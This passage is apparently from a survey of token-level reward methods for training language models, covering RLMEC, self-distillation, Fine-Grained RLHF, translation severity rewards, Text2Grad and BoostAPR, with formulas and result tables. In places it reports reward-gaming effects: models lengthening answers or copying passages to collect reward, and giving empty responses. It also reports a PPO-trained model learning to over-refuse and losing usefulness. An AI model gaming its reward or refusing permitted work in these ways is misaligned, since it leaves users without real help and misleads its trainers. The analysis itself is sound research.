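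This method needs no reviser or alignment. But each output predicts how the response will turn out if it continues, which PPO's value model already estimates. Using the new model as both the reward model and the value model cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, but the trained language models were no better than before. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, an 8B version scored 44.9, while a 72B model trained on labelled steps scored 78.3. The difference in size explains some of the gap.

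*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) also derives token scores from preference pairs alone. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) uses whole-response preferences too, but scores sentences, on the grounds that scoring whole responses is too coarse.

*BALTO* (2026) also uses labels of +1, −1 and 0 for reinforcement learning, but gets them by checking facts. It splits a response into claims, verifies each one and traces the result back to the tokens. A token directly responsible for a false claim gets −1, and the harmless tokens in the same claim get 0. In the Sydney answer, "Sydney" would get −1 and "The capital of Australia is" would get 0. If the checker treats Sydney's position on the coast as a separate claim, "coastal" might get +1 because that claim is true, whereas an edit label marks the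 word negative.

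## Can a model that writes corrections score tokens without a diff?

A model that has learned to write corrections can score the tokens of the original response without a diff, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Given the question, the flawed answer and the words "The capital of Australia is", it should assign "Sydney" a low probability. Edit labels, by contrast, require a finished revision whose tokens have been aligned with those of the original.

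Scoring tokens by the probability the model gives them helps with words that a diff mislabels. The model scores "a" after reading "The capital of Australia is Sydney ,", where "a" is a natural next word. "Coastal" may avoid a penalty too. The scores can also reveal omissions. If the model would have added ", an inland city" to "The capital of Australia is Canberra .", it gives the full stop a low probability. However, an acceptable token can also get a low probability merely because the model would have phrased the sentence differently.

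### RLMEC's rewriting model

*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) bases its method, RLMEC, on this idea. The researchers sampled solutions to reasoning problems from the language model they wanted to improve and kept the wrong ones. They gave Claude 2 the question, a correct solution and the wrong solution. Claude 2 identified the first wrong step, then rewrote the solution from there with as few changes as possible, guided by handwritten examples. The researchers trained a copy of the language model to do both tasks using Claude 2's answers, and used this copy as the reward model.

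To score a new solution, the reward model reads the question, the correct solution and the sampled solution. It then computes the probability $p_t$ of each sampled token, given the sampled tokens before it. The reward is

$$r_t=\mathrm{clip}(p_t-0.5,\ \alpha,\ \beta)$$

where clipping replaces any value below $\alpha$ with $\alpha$ and any value above $\beta$ with $\beta$. For wrong solutions, $\alpha$ is −0.1 and $\beta$ is 0, so a token with a probability above 0.5 gets no reward and a token below 0.4 gets the full penalty of −0.1. For correct solutions the limits are 0 and 0.5, so probable tokens gain up to 0.5 and improbable ones lose nothing.

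A threshold of 0.5 is strict for ordinary prose, where several good words can share the probability and none reaches half. It presumably works here because the model has the sampled solution in its context and has learned to change little, so it mostly copies, and copied tokens get probabilities near 1.

Unlike TLCR's discriminator, RLMEC's reward model receives the correct solution as input, so RLMEC only works on prompts that come with one.

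The rewards also enter training differently. RLMEC keeps PPO's ratio between a token's current and earlier probability, but it has no value model and multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own reward. The reward is in effect a loss weight on sampled text, so a penalty on "Sydney" doesn't also penalize the words before it.

RLMEC still uses a diff in one place, where the language model learns to imitate a corrected solution that the reward model writes. Levenshtein alignment finds the tokens that the rewrite added or substituted. These get a weight of $\gamma$, and all other tokens get $\phi\gamma$, where $\phi$ reduces their influence. Chen and colleagues call this regularisation meant to keep the reinforcement learning stable.

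### RLMEC's results depend on the imitation

Chen and colleagues tested RLMEC on Llama 2 models already fine-tuned for question answering or mathematics. Each score is the average accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Method | Questions, 7B | Maths, 7B | Questions, 13B | Maths, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.89 | 36.95 | 64.70 | 41.04 |
| PPO, one reward per response | 55.69 | 35.78 | 64.61 | 40.86 |
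| DPO | 60.42 | 24.49 | 66.43 | 30.11 |
| FIGA | 54.88 | – | 55.15 | – |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples and the reward model's rewrites | 60.85 | 38.12 | 66.30 | 42.96 |
| RLMEC | 62.12 | 38.23 | 68.61 | 44.31 |

The comparison with the fine-tuning row is the most informative, because fine-tuning uses the same reward model's rewrites without token rewards. RLMEC scores 0.11 to 2.31 points higher.

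An ablation on the 13B models separates the parts further.

| Variant | ECQA | ARC | GSM8k | MMLU maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.12 | 62.46 | 56.63 | 41.27 |
| Full RLMEC | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
| No token-level supervision | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Imitation only | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
| Token rewards without imitation | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

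Averaged over these four tests, RLMEC scores 2.9 points higher than the starting model, and imitation alone scores 2.0 points higher. Token-level supervision accounts for about 0.4 points of RLMEC's gain. Without imitation, the token rewards make the model worse than before training, and its accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school math problems, drops from 56.63% to 7.35%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the search space, in which token rewards alone give a model little help in finding a correct solution to a hard problem. The printed update rule suggests another possible cause. PPO normally stops changing a token's probability once the probability ratio passes a limit. RLMEC's formula applies the limit to the coefficient instead, and for a fully penalised token in the 13B runs, the coefficient's magnitude never falls below 0.06. If the code follows the formula, training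 keeps lowering the token's probability however rare the token becomes, as it does with FIGA's unfiltered penalty.

A larger reward model did not help a smaller language model. On question answering, the 7B model scored 62.12 with a 7B reward model and 61.32 with a 13B one. The 13B model also did best with a 13B reward model. Chen and colleagues suggest that two models with the same starting point have similar distributions. If so, the reward model would phrase most things as the language model does, and would be less likely to give an acceptable token a low score.

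### Comparing a response with the model's own correction

RLMEC needs a teacher that writes minimal corrections. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, used ordinary preference pairs instead. Their reward model reads a prompt and the rejected response, and learns to write the chosen one. When it reads the chosen response, it learns to reproduce it unchanged. The loss adds the two tasks:

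$$-\log P(y^w\mid x,y^l)-\log P(y^w\mid x,y^w)$$

To score a new response, the reward model first writes its own version. The response's tokens get +1 until the two versions first differ. From that point on, the reward model predicts each token of the response from the response's preceding tokens. A token gets −1 if it differs from the prediction and 0 if it matches.

If the reward model corrects the Sydney answer to the revision used throughout, the five opening words get +1 each and "Sydney" gets −1. The comma and "a" that follow both get 0 if the reward model would also continue "Sydney" with them. But preference pairs usually contain two independently written answers, so the reward model may well begin its version with "Australia's capital is Canberra". Then "The" gets −1 and no token can get +1, so the score penalises the answer's wording before it reaches the error.

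The rule also ignores how close a prediction was. If the reward model gives "coastal" a probability of 0.44 and "harbour" 0.45, "coastal" gets the same −1 as "Sydney".

Zhou and colleagues tested the method by training Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on safe dialogue, dialogue summaries and summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The token-level version still averaged a win rate of 76.9% against PPO with an ordinary reward model. When the researchers added up the token scores and gave PPO only the total, the average was 73.5% (calculated from their six results). Most of the advantage over ordinary PPO therefore came from teaching the reward model to write, and only a little from placing the scores on individual tokens.

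Where the scores were placed mattered more for safety. Ordinary PPO taught Llama2-7B to refuse, and the model's usefulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23. It fell to −8.22 with summed scores and to −4.03 with token scores. The token-level model also had the highest safety win rate against the starting model, at 81%.

Zhou and colleagues needed the positive scores to keep the model from often giving empty responses. With negative scores alone, Gemma-2B gave an empty response 68.5% of the time and Llama2-7B did so 86% of the time. TLCR's responses were also shorter without positive rewards.

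### The same model with and without feedback

Recent work often needs no separate reward model. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let the language model answer a question and then show the same model some feedback $f$, such as an error message or a successful attempt at the same problem. The feedback changes the probabilities of the tokens in the original answer. The change becomes the token's advantage:

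$$A_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In one example, the model writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The advantages are close to zero almost everywhere and negative where the end of the range has to change, even though the model was never given a corrected function.

The subtraction removes part of the problem that RLMEC's fixed threshold creates. In the table below, the model's own probabilities for the last three tokens come from the FIGA example, and the other probabilities are invented. The correcting model is the trained rewriter for RLMEC and the same language model with feedback for the log-ratio. It gives slightly more probability to the wording "The capital city of Australia", so it gives "of" a lower probability after "capital".

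| Token | Edit label | Model's own probability | Correcting model's probability | RLMEC reward | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | neutral | 0.8 | 0.35 | −0.1 | −0.83 |
| Sydney | negative | 0.7 | 0.02 | −0.1 | −3.56 |
| a | negative | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.06 |
| coastal | negative | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.05 | +0.41 |

Neither score penalises "a", but both penalise "of", which is only a matter of taste. RLMEC penalises "of" as heavily as "Sydney", because both fall below 0.4, while the log-ratio penalises it less than a quarter as heavily as "Sydney". RLMEC also penalises "coastal", although the correcting model gives it a higher probability than the original model did.

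The log-ratio can also score tokens that the model did not write. After "The capital of Australia is", the feedback raises the probability of "Canberra", so training can make "Canberra" more likely even if the model sampled "Sydney". Hübotter and colleagues compare probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens at each position. This worked better than using only the most likely token, and both beat using one averaged advantage per response. The averaged version still beat GRPO, so the feedback helps even without token-level scores.

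On recent programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with the full method and 41.2% with GRPO. The gains were small for weaker models, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with the method than with GRPO. A model that can't use feedback to find its mistake produces unreliable advantages.

### Self-Distillation Zero

In the experiments so far, the feedback contains an explanation or a correct solution. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur et al., 2026) tests whether a model can manage with only its own attempt and a verdict of right or wrong. Without further training, it mostly can't. When Qwen3-4B was told whether its answers to competition problems were right and then asked to revise them, its accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 60.7%.

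They therefore train the model to revise first. It answers 10,000 questions once each. If an answer is wrong, they add a sentence to the prompt stating that the response is not correct and that the model will start over; if it is right, the added sentence states that the model will rephrase it. The model writes three revisions of each answer, and they keep 6,000 revisions that reach the correct result. They then fine-tune the model both to revise a given attempt and to write the attempt, verdict and revision from the question alone.

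In the second phase, the model answers each of 9,000 further questions once. The reviser, a copy of the model frozen at the end of the first phase, reads each complete attempt and the verdict. It then goes through the attempt again and predicts a probability distribution for each next token. Training moves the model's own distributions towards the reviser's. Unlike RLMEC, this method does not require a minimal edit.

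The table shows average accuracy over eight mathematics and programming benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| GRPO | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| First phase only | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| Second phase only | 51.4 | – |
| Both phases | 60.3 | 51.5 |

The first phase, ordinary fine-tuning on revisions, supplies most of the gain. The second, token-level phase adds 2.7 points for Qwen and 1.2 for Olmo. It has a larger effect on length, shortening Qwen's answers to one set of competition problems from 8,458 tokens after the first phase to 3,518, with slightly higher accuracy. The second phase hardly helps without the first, so the model's ability to revise limits how good the scores can be.

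He and colleagues also measured where the reviser disagrees with the original. They sorted the tokens of each response by the size of the disagreement and averaged over 200 responses, separately for right and wrong answers. In wrong answers, a small fraction of the tokens carried most of the disagreement. In right answers it was spread much more evenly. (They call the log-ratio a "reward" but subtract in the opposite order, so a large positive value means that training makes the token less likely.)

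The concentration is consistent with the reviser locating mistakes but doesn't prove that it does, because strong disagreement could also fall on a few tokens that are not mistakes. The direct evidence is an illustrated example in which the strongest penalties fall on a faulty symmetry argument and the model is rewarded for switching to coordinates. The reviser also received different instructions for right and wrong answers, and a request to rephrase could by itself spread mild disagreement over the whole text.

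### What the correcting model reads

The text in the correcting model's prompt strongly affects whether such scores reflect errors or differences in style. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared several versions of this text on mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B.

When given a complete reference solution, the model marked down nearly every token of the original answer, even when that answer was entirely correct, because the reference used different notation and steps. A larger model then wrote a critique that copied the correct steps word for word and replaced the first wrong step. With this critique, the correct steps got positive scores, and the negative scores clustered around the error. If the critique only stated that a step was correct, without repeating it, the model marked down the correct tokens again. If the critique quoted the wrong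 step before correcting it, nearly all scores were positive and no longer showed where the error was.

Kara and Ersoy attribute this to a language model's tendency to copy sequences from its prompt. For the Sydney answer, the feedback should therefore contain "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which protects the first five words without giving the model "Sydney" to copy. This feedback is close to a minimal revision, although no program aligns it with the original.

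The model answered 35.8% of test questions correctly with the step-by-step critique, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems with 12 attempts each, so the critique's lead over the reference solution was 19 answers out of 360. The researchers also used the same problems to choose each method's best checkpoint.

Hübotter and colleagues similarly found that accuracy after training was lower when the prompt included the model's own attempt (44.5%) than when it didn't (48.3%). Self-Distillation Zero puts the whole attempt in the prompt, including its errors. Its first phase may be necessary partly because it teaches the reviser to depart from an attempt it would otherwise copy.

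Other papers try to make the scores more reliable after computing them. *GEAR* (2026) uses the gap between the two log-probabilities only to adjust the advantages from ordinary reinforcement learning, and *Learning What to Distill* (2026) selects which positions to train on. *AVSD* (2026) combines several kinds of context. It counted how many of the 20 tokens with the largest scores in wrong answers had a positive sign. Scores based on one kind of context had mixed signs, while the combined scores were more consistently negative. This count is only a rough measure of accuracy, because a wrong answer can contain good tokens that deserve a positive score.

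Long reasoning is harder to score. A model may write "perhaps Sydney", check, and settle on Canberra. A scorer that has been given the answer could mark down "Sydney", even though considering it was reasonable. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with a related method whose scorer is given a full solution. When the model reasoned at length during training, its accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell by 8 to 11 points. With that reasoning turned off during training, accuracy stayed about the same on two benchmarks and fell by 3 points on the third.

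## How do marked error spans become rewards?

An edit alignment labels "a" in the Sydney answer negative, although the word was never an error. In 2023, Wu and colleagues introduced Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which instead starts from errors that people have marked. A separate reward model learns to detect each type of error, and PPO trains the language model on the resulting rewards, each of which applies to a stretch of text. One can also turn such marks into preference pairs.

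### What the annotators marked, and what happened to their corrections

In the main experiment, Google's T5-large read a question and some Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer of a few sentences. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer 3,353 more questions. Fifteen annotators examined one answer to each question.

Annotators marked every span that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and every span with facts that the passages contradicted or did not support. They did not fact-check spans they had already marked as irrelevant. Missing information has no words to mark, so they judged completeness for the whole answer and identified the passage sentences that contained the missing facts. Of the marked spans, 76% concerned relevance, repetition or coherence, and 75% of the answers were incomplete. Annotation took about six minutes per question, the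 same as comparing four answers in pairs.

The annotators also wrote a corrected version of each answer, with instructions to make "minimal local edits". FIGA and TLCR rely on this kind of revision, but Wu and colleagues describe using theirs only to train the completeness model, without aligning it with the original answer. A program matches each part of the corrected answer to the passage sentence it most resembles, which gives a list of the passage sentences that a complete answer draws on. It builds the same kind of list for each of four newly sampled answers and ranks them by how well their lists match the corrected answer's list. This gave 6,821 pairs in which one answer was more complete than the other.

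The data therefore contain both error marks and minimal corrections for the same answers. Comparing the two would show directly how often an edit label falls on an actual error, but the paper reports no such comparison.

### Why the marks were widened

Two annotators independently marked 300 of the answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but much more often agreed on whether a longer piece of text contained one. They agreed on 83% of sub-sentences (the parts of a sentence between commas or semicolons) for relevance, 92% of sentences for facts, and 85% of whole answers for completeness.

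The 83% agreement on relevance is a somewhat stronger result than the 85% on completeness, because less agreement would be expected by chance. About half of the sub-sentences in the training data contained a relevance error, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 50% of them. Since 75% of answers were incomplete, two people judging completeness at random at that rate would agree about 63% of the time.

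Because of this pattern, Wu and colleagues widened the marks. They counted a whole sub-sentence as faulty if a relevance mark overlapped it, and a whole sentence as faulty if a factual mark overlapped it.

In the Sydney answer, an annotator would presumably mark only "Sydney" as false, which is more precise than the three negative labels from the edit alignment. Widening then extends that mark to all eleven tokens, so the final label is less precise than the diff. An annotator might also mark "a coastal city" as irrelevant, but the researchers discarded relevance marks shorter than five words because most of them carried little information or came from overly strict annotators.

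### From classifiers to token rewards

The relevance and fact models are classifiers built on Longformer, a network designed for long texts. Each receives the question and the answer, with a separator before each segment of the answer, and predicts at each separator whether the next segment contains an error. The fact classifier also receives the passages. The reward is +1 if the classifier predicts no error and −1 if it predicts an error. The completeness model outputs one number for the whole answer and learns from the pairs with the same loss as InstructGPT's reward model.

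The reward on token $t$ combines all three with the KL penalty:

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ indexes the error types, and $j$ indexes the $L_k$ segments the answer is split into for type $k$. $T_j^k$ is the last token of segment $j$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 on that token and 0 on all others. $R_k$ is the output of the reward model for type $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight. The main runs used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

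Suppose both classifiers label the Sydney answer correctly and mark nothing as irrelevant. The comma ends the first sub-sentence, so it gets +0.3 for relevance. The full stop ends both the second sub-sentence and the sentence, so it gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the false fact, or −0.2 in total, plus the completeness reward.

"Sydney" has no reward of its own apart from the KL penalty, so the −0.5 affects it only through the advantage. Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95. With $\gamma$ at 1, a reward five tokens later is multiplied by $0.95^5$, or 0.77, so the penalty for the false fact adds about −0.39 to the advantage of "Sydney". It adds −0.45 to the advantage of "coastal", which is closer to the full stop. The harmless word therefore gets the larger penalty before the value model's predictions are included, and only an accurate value model can correct this.

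### The incentive to write more

With a relevance weight of 0.3, an answer with four sub-sentences, one of them faulty, receives a total reward of 3 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6. A fifth, clean sub-sentence raises the total to 0.9. Error-free text is rewarded even if nobody would have changed it, so the model can increase its total reward by writing more, as it can with TLCR.

The relevance and fact rewards can also have opposite signs. An accurate but irrelevant sentence gets 0.5 for its facts and loses the relevance weight for each sub-sentence. The table shows the total for three relevance weights, along with the results of training with each. The percentages come from the two classifiers.

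| Relevance weight | Accurate, irrelevant sentence with one sub-sentence | The same with two | Average answer length | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 109.63 | 42.5% | 86.0% |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 98.66 | 51.3% | 81.6% |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 | 74.92 | 63.7% | 76.0% |

The lengths (probably in tokens) are consistent with these sums. At a weight of 0.2, copying an accurate two-part sentence from the passages earns a positive total reward even if it has nothing to do with the question. Wu and colleagues present the weights as a way to adapt a model to users who want shorter or fuller answers. But someone has to balance the weights, which the researchers did by searching over combinations.

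Removing one reward model altogether upset that balance. Without the relevance reward, the average answer length on the development set rose from 101.76 to 179.31, and the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the fact reward, the average fell to 78.08, and the model tended to answer directly without using the passages and invented more of what it wrote.

### Results on GPT-2 and T5

The cleanest test of where to put the reward uses no marked spans. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue web text without becoming toxic, using Perspective, a public toxicity detector that scores text from 0 to 1. In one run, the reward was 1 minus the score of the full text. In the other, each sentence's reward was the score before the sentence minus the score after it. These rewards sum to the starting score minus the final one, so for a given prompt the total differs from the whole-text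 reward only by a constant, and the two runs differ only in where the reward is placed.

The untrained model had a toxicity of 0.192 (the worst of four samples, averaged over prompts). Training with the whole-text reward lowered it to 0.130, and training with sentence rewards lowered it to 0.081. Perplexity, used here as a rough measure of fluency, rose from 9.58 for the untrained model to 11.75 with the whole-text reward and 9.77 with sentence rewards.

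The two runs also used different KL penalties, because the researchers tuned each run separately to reach a similar perplexity. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0.3 for the whole-text reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. The researchers had found that a stronger penalty leaves more toxicity, so this difference may explain part of the gap. But a weaker penalty should also have made the text less fluent, and the run with sentence rewards produced more fluent text.

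On question answering, annotators compared 200 answers from Fine-Grained RLHF with those of a T5 model trained on a single preference score. They preferred Fine-Grained RLHF in 61 cases (30.5%) and the other model in 49 (24.5%), and called the remaining 45% ties. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Fine-Grained RLHF had a clearer lead in completeness, with 39 wins to 19. The annotators also found fewer factual and relevance errors in its answers.

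The classifiers were far from reliable. The relevance model was right on 69.6% of sub-sentences and the fact model on 77.8% of sentences. In the training data, 68% of the sentences with a factual label had no error, so if the test data are similar, always predicting "no error" would be right about 68% of the time. But more than 80% of the factual errors occurred where the T5 model answered the question directly, and the fact model detected over 80% of those.

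The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the model trained on overall preferences. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than one type of error. But people chose the preferred answers, while a program ranked the answers for completeness. The program's rule is more consistent, so it is probably easier to learn.

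All these results come from 2023 and used models that are very small by current standards. Later work has mostly kept local rewards but replaced the annotators with software.

### Error severity in machine translation

Machine translation already has tools that find error spans, such as xCOMET, which predicts which stretches of a translation are wrong and whether each error is minor, major or critical. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) converts these predictions into rewards for PPO. Every word in a span gets the number assigned to the span's severity, and the pieces of a split word share that word's reward. Wu and colleagues instead put the reward at the end of a segment.

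The choice of reward values affected the results. The researchers trained NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on English–French data with five sets of values. The last column shows COMET22, an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Reward values | Correct | Minor error | Major error | Critical error | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | – | – | – | 86.01 |
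| Two values | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Standard penalties for translation errors | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Standard penalties, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| The researchers' own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| The researchers' own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Only one set improved on fine-tuning. The two-value set, which resembles the +1 and −1 of Fine-Grained RLHF, did not help.

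Ramos and colleagues attribute the success of their values to gradual steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reversed version also changes by a factor of two at each step. The successful version has its largest step, 4 points, between a correct word and a minor error, and its smallest, 1 point, between a major error and a critical one. The reversed version has these the other way around. The signs also differ, since the successful version gives even a critical error +1. One experiment isn't enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

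In the French results, character overlap with the reference translation fell by about seven points or more from its fine-tuned level with all five sets of values. Word overlap, which usually moves with character overlap, stayed close to its fine-tuned level except with the reversed standard penalties. The researchers suggest that training on token-level features may have reduced character-level accuracy, but the drop does not appear in their German results.

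Another experiment tested whether the placement of the severity values matters by averaging them into one score per translation. On English–German news, NLLB scored 87.18 on COMET22 after fine-tuning, 87.10 after training on the averaged score and 88.27 after training on word rewards. For Tower, a 7B translation model, the scores on a newer test set were 72.18, 72.41 and 74.66.

Human judgments support this only in part. Two professional translators rated 200 of NLLB's German translations from 0 to 100. One gave the word-reward model 66.9 and a sentence-reward model 66.8, and the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. Automatic measures had shown a clear lead for the word-reward model on the same test set, perhaps because COMET22 and xCOMET are related and give high scores to the same kinds of translation. With Tower on the newer test set, the word-reward model averaged 82.6, 2.3 points higher than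 the sentence-reward model, and its lead was larger for longer texts.

### From written critiques to spans

xCOMET works only for translation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, start from written criticism, which people and language models can supply for almost any text. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a short critique, and then quotes the phrases that the critique supports as good or poor. For summaries it may quote at most two of each. Llama-3.1-8B learns to produce the critique and the lists of phrases for new responses. A program finds the phrases in the response and gives +1 to each token in a good one, −1 to each token in a poor one and 0 to all other tokens. PPO then uses these rewards together with the KL penalty.

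If the critique quotes only "Sydney", the −1 is placed on that word and doesn't penalize the words after it, whereas a −1 on the full stop also penalizes "coastal". An early reward is also discounted less for the tokens leading up to it. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with $\gamma\lambda$ at 0.95, a reward placed 20 tokens before the end counts about 2.8 times as much for those tokens as the same reward on the last token. For "Sydney", five tokens before the end, the factor is only 1.3. The advantage of placing rewards early therefore grows with length, as it did in the translation results.

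This scheme handles omissions badly. In the paper's example, GPT-4o criticises a summary for leaving out a writer's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. It marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the poor phrases. Neither phrase is the error, but the instructions allow GPT-4o to mark phrases that more important content could replace. The penalty discourages those phrases but doesn't teach the model to write the missing information.

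The 8B reward model reproduces GPT-4o's labels only moderately well. Precision is the share of the reward model's marked tokens that GPT-4o also marked, and recall is the share of GPT-4o's marked tokens that the reward model also marked.

| Task | Good, precision | Good, recall | Poor, precision | Poor, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| General questions | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
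| Code | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

On general questions, the reward model's precision is 0.46, meaning that more than half of the tokens it penalises lie outside the phrases GPT-4o marked as poor. Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall, because a reward with the wrong sign misdirects training, while a missing one only leaves less to learn from. By that standard, the low precision is a weakness. It is more serious if the wrongly penalised tokens were good rather than neutral, but the figures don't show which they were.

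Text2Grad nevertheless gave the best result on all three tasks.

| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (% solved) | General questions (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.195 | 61.1 | 22.6 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
| PPO, one score per response | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad without reasoning or critique | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

In the fourth row, GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning and writing a critique. Span rewards then did worse than ordinary PPO on two of the three tasks, and on code they left the model worse than before training. Local rewards helped on those tasks only when the marks were good enough. Labelling more text didn't help. The version with selected phrases labelled about 30% of the tokens in each summary. Another version labelled about 70%, many of them function words such as "the" and "of", and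 scored 0.196, about the same as the starting model.

### Spreading one score over the lines of a patch

In program repair, the model's output is a list of edits. A patch contains the lines to delete and the lines to add, with a few unchanged lines around them for context, so a program can find the edited lines without aligning two texts. *BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this format to divide a single score among the edits.

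One reward model gives the whole patch a score $s$. Another gives each run of edited lines a score $s_\ell$, which a softmax converts into a share:

$$w_\ell=\frac{\exp(s_\ell/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/\tau)},\qquad \tau=0.5$$

Each token in run $\ell$ gets the reward $s\,w_\ell/n_\ell$, where $s$ is the patch's score, $w_\ell$ is the run's share of it, and $n_\ell$ is the number of tokens in the run. Context lines get 0. If a patch scores 0.8 and its two runs of edits score 1 and 0, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12, so the runs receive total rewards of about 0.70 and 0.10. The shares sum to 1, so writing more lines doesn't by itself raise the total reward, whereas it can in Fine-Grained RLHF.

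The formula works best when the patch score is positive. With a negative score, the lines that the second model rates highest would get the largest penalty. The training targets limit this problem because they add credit for a patch that applies and for the tests it passes, and subtract only a length penalty.

The labels for the line model come from running the code. If a patch passes all tests, every edited span is labeled good. If a test fails, the program uses the stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the failure) and labels the edited lines on that path as bad. This method produced 62% of the labels from failed patches. A rougher rule, based on which functions appeared in the trace, produced 27%, and the other 11% got a uniform label. People who checked the labels agreed with 82% of those from the first method and 64% of those from the rougher rule.

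Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Li and colleagues trained on Python bugs and tested on both Python and Java.

| How the score reaches the tokens | SWE-bench Verified (Python) | Defects4J (Java) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-patch score, no line model | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| Spread evenly over all tokens | 37.6% | 17.8% |
| Divided among blocks of nearby edits | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| Divided among program statements | 40.3% | 22.1% |
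| Divided among runs of edited lines | 40.7% | 24.8% |

The line model added 2.4 points on Python, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.6, and 5.6 points on Java. This evidence is stronger than in most work on token rewards because the researchers repeated the Python training with three random seeds. But most of the improvement came from the whole-patch score. Before any reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model solved 23.4% of the Python bugs, and PPO with that score alone added 14.9 points.

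Label quality also mattered here. The line model added 3.6 points on bugs similar to those with direct stack-trace labels, but only 1.1 points on bugs similar to those with rougher labels.

### Keeping each sub-sentence's reward separate

In all the PPO methods above, a token's advantage includes later rewards. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove this connection in *Beyond Saying Less*. They train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that describes images, and divide its descriptions into sub-sentences. Each sub-sentence gets one reward, which becomes the advantage of every token in it. They use no value model, and an error in one sub-sentence does not change the advantages in the others.

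The rewards come from a table that records which of 160 kinds of object appear in each of 5,000 images. A sub-sentence that names an absent object gets a penalty, no matter how many objects in the image it also names. One that names only objects in the image gets a reward, mostly for those the description hasn't already mentioned. One that names no object gets a small penalty, to discourage vague filler.

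In the Sydney answer, this rule would give all seven tokens up to the comma the same negative advantage, which lowers their probability, and would give "a coastal city" its own reward. The opening words would not lose much probability in the long run, because answers that continue with "Canberra" would raise it again. Unlike PPO, however, the rule can't penalise an early choice for an error that it causes in a later sub-sentence.

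Long and colleagues chose this design because whole-response rewards had taught the model to say less. A reward based only on the rate of invented objects cut that rate to 4%, but the descriptions left out many real objects. A whole-response reward that also counted real objects had the opposite effect and raised the rate of invented objects to 17%. Rewarding each object separately was unstable, and both the rate of invented objects and the coverage of real ones rose.

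With sub-sentence rewards, the descriptions covered 69.6% of real objects, up from 50.5%, and the rate of invented objects fell from 11.8% to 9.4%. The closest control is the whole-response reward that counted both real and invented objects, since it also rewarded coverage. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward placement, though, because the whole-response reward had no rule that one invented object cancels the credit for the real ones beside it.

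## How are edited tokens weighted when training on pairs of responses?

FIGA and SALT sum separate terms for the revised and the original response. DPO contrasts the two responses inside one logarithm, but it accepts token weights just as easily, because its loss already contains a sum over tokens. With $d_t$ again the log-ratio of token $t$ between the model in training and the reference model, a weighted version is

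$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\sum_t w_t\,d_t(y^w)-\beta\sum_t v_t\,d_t(y^l)$$

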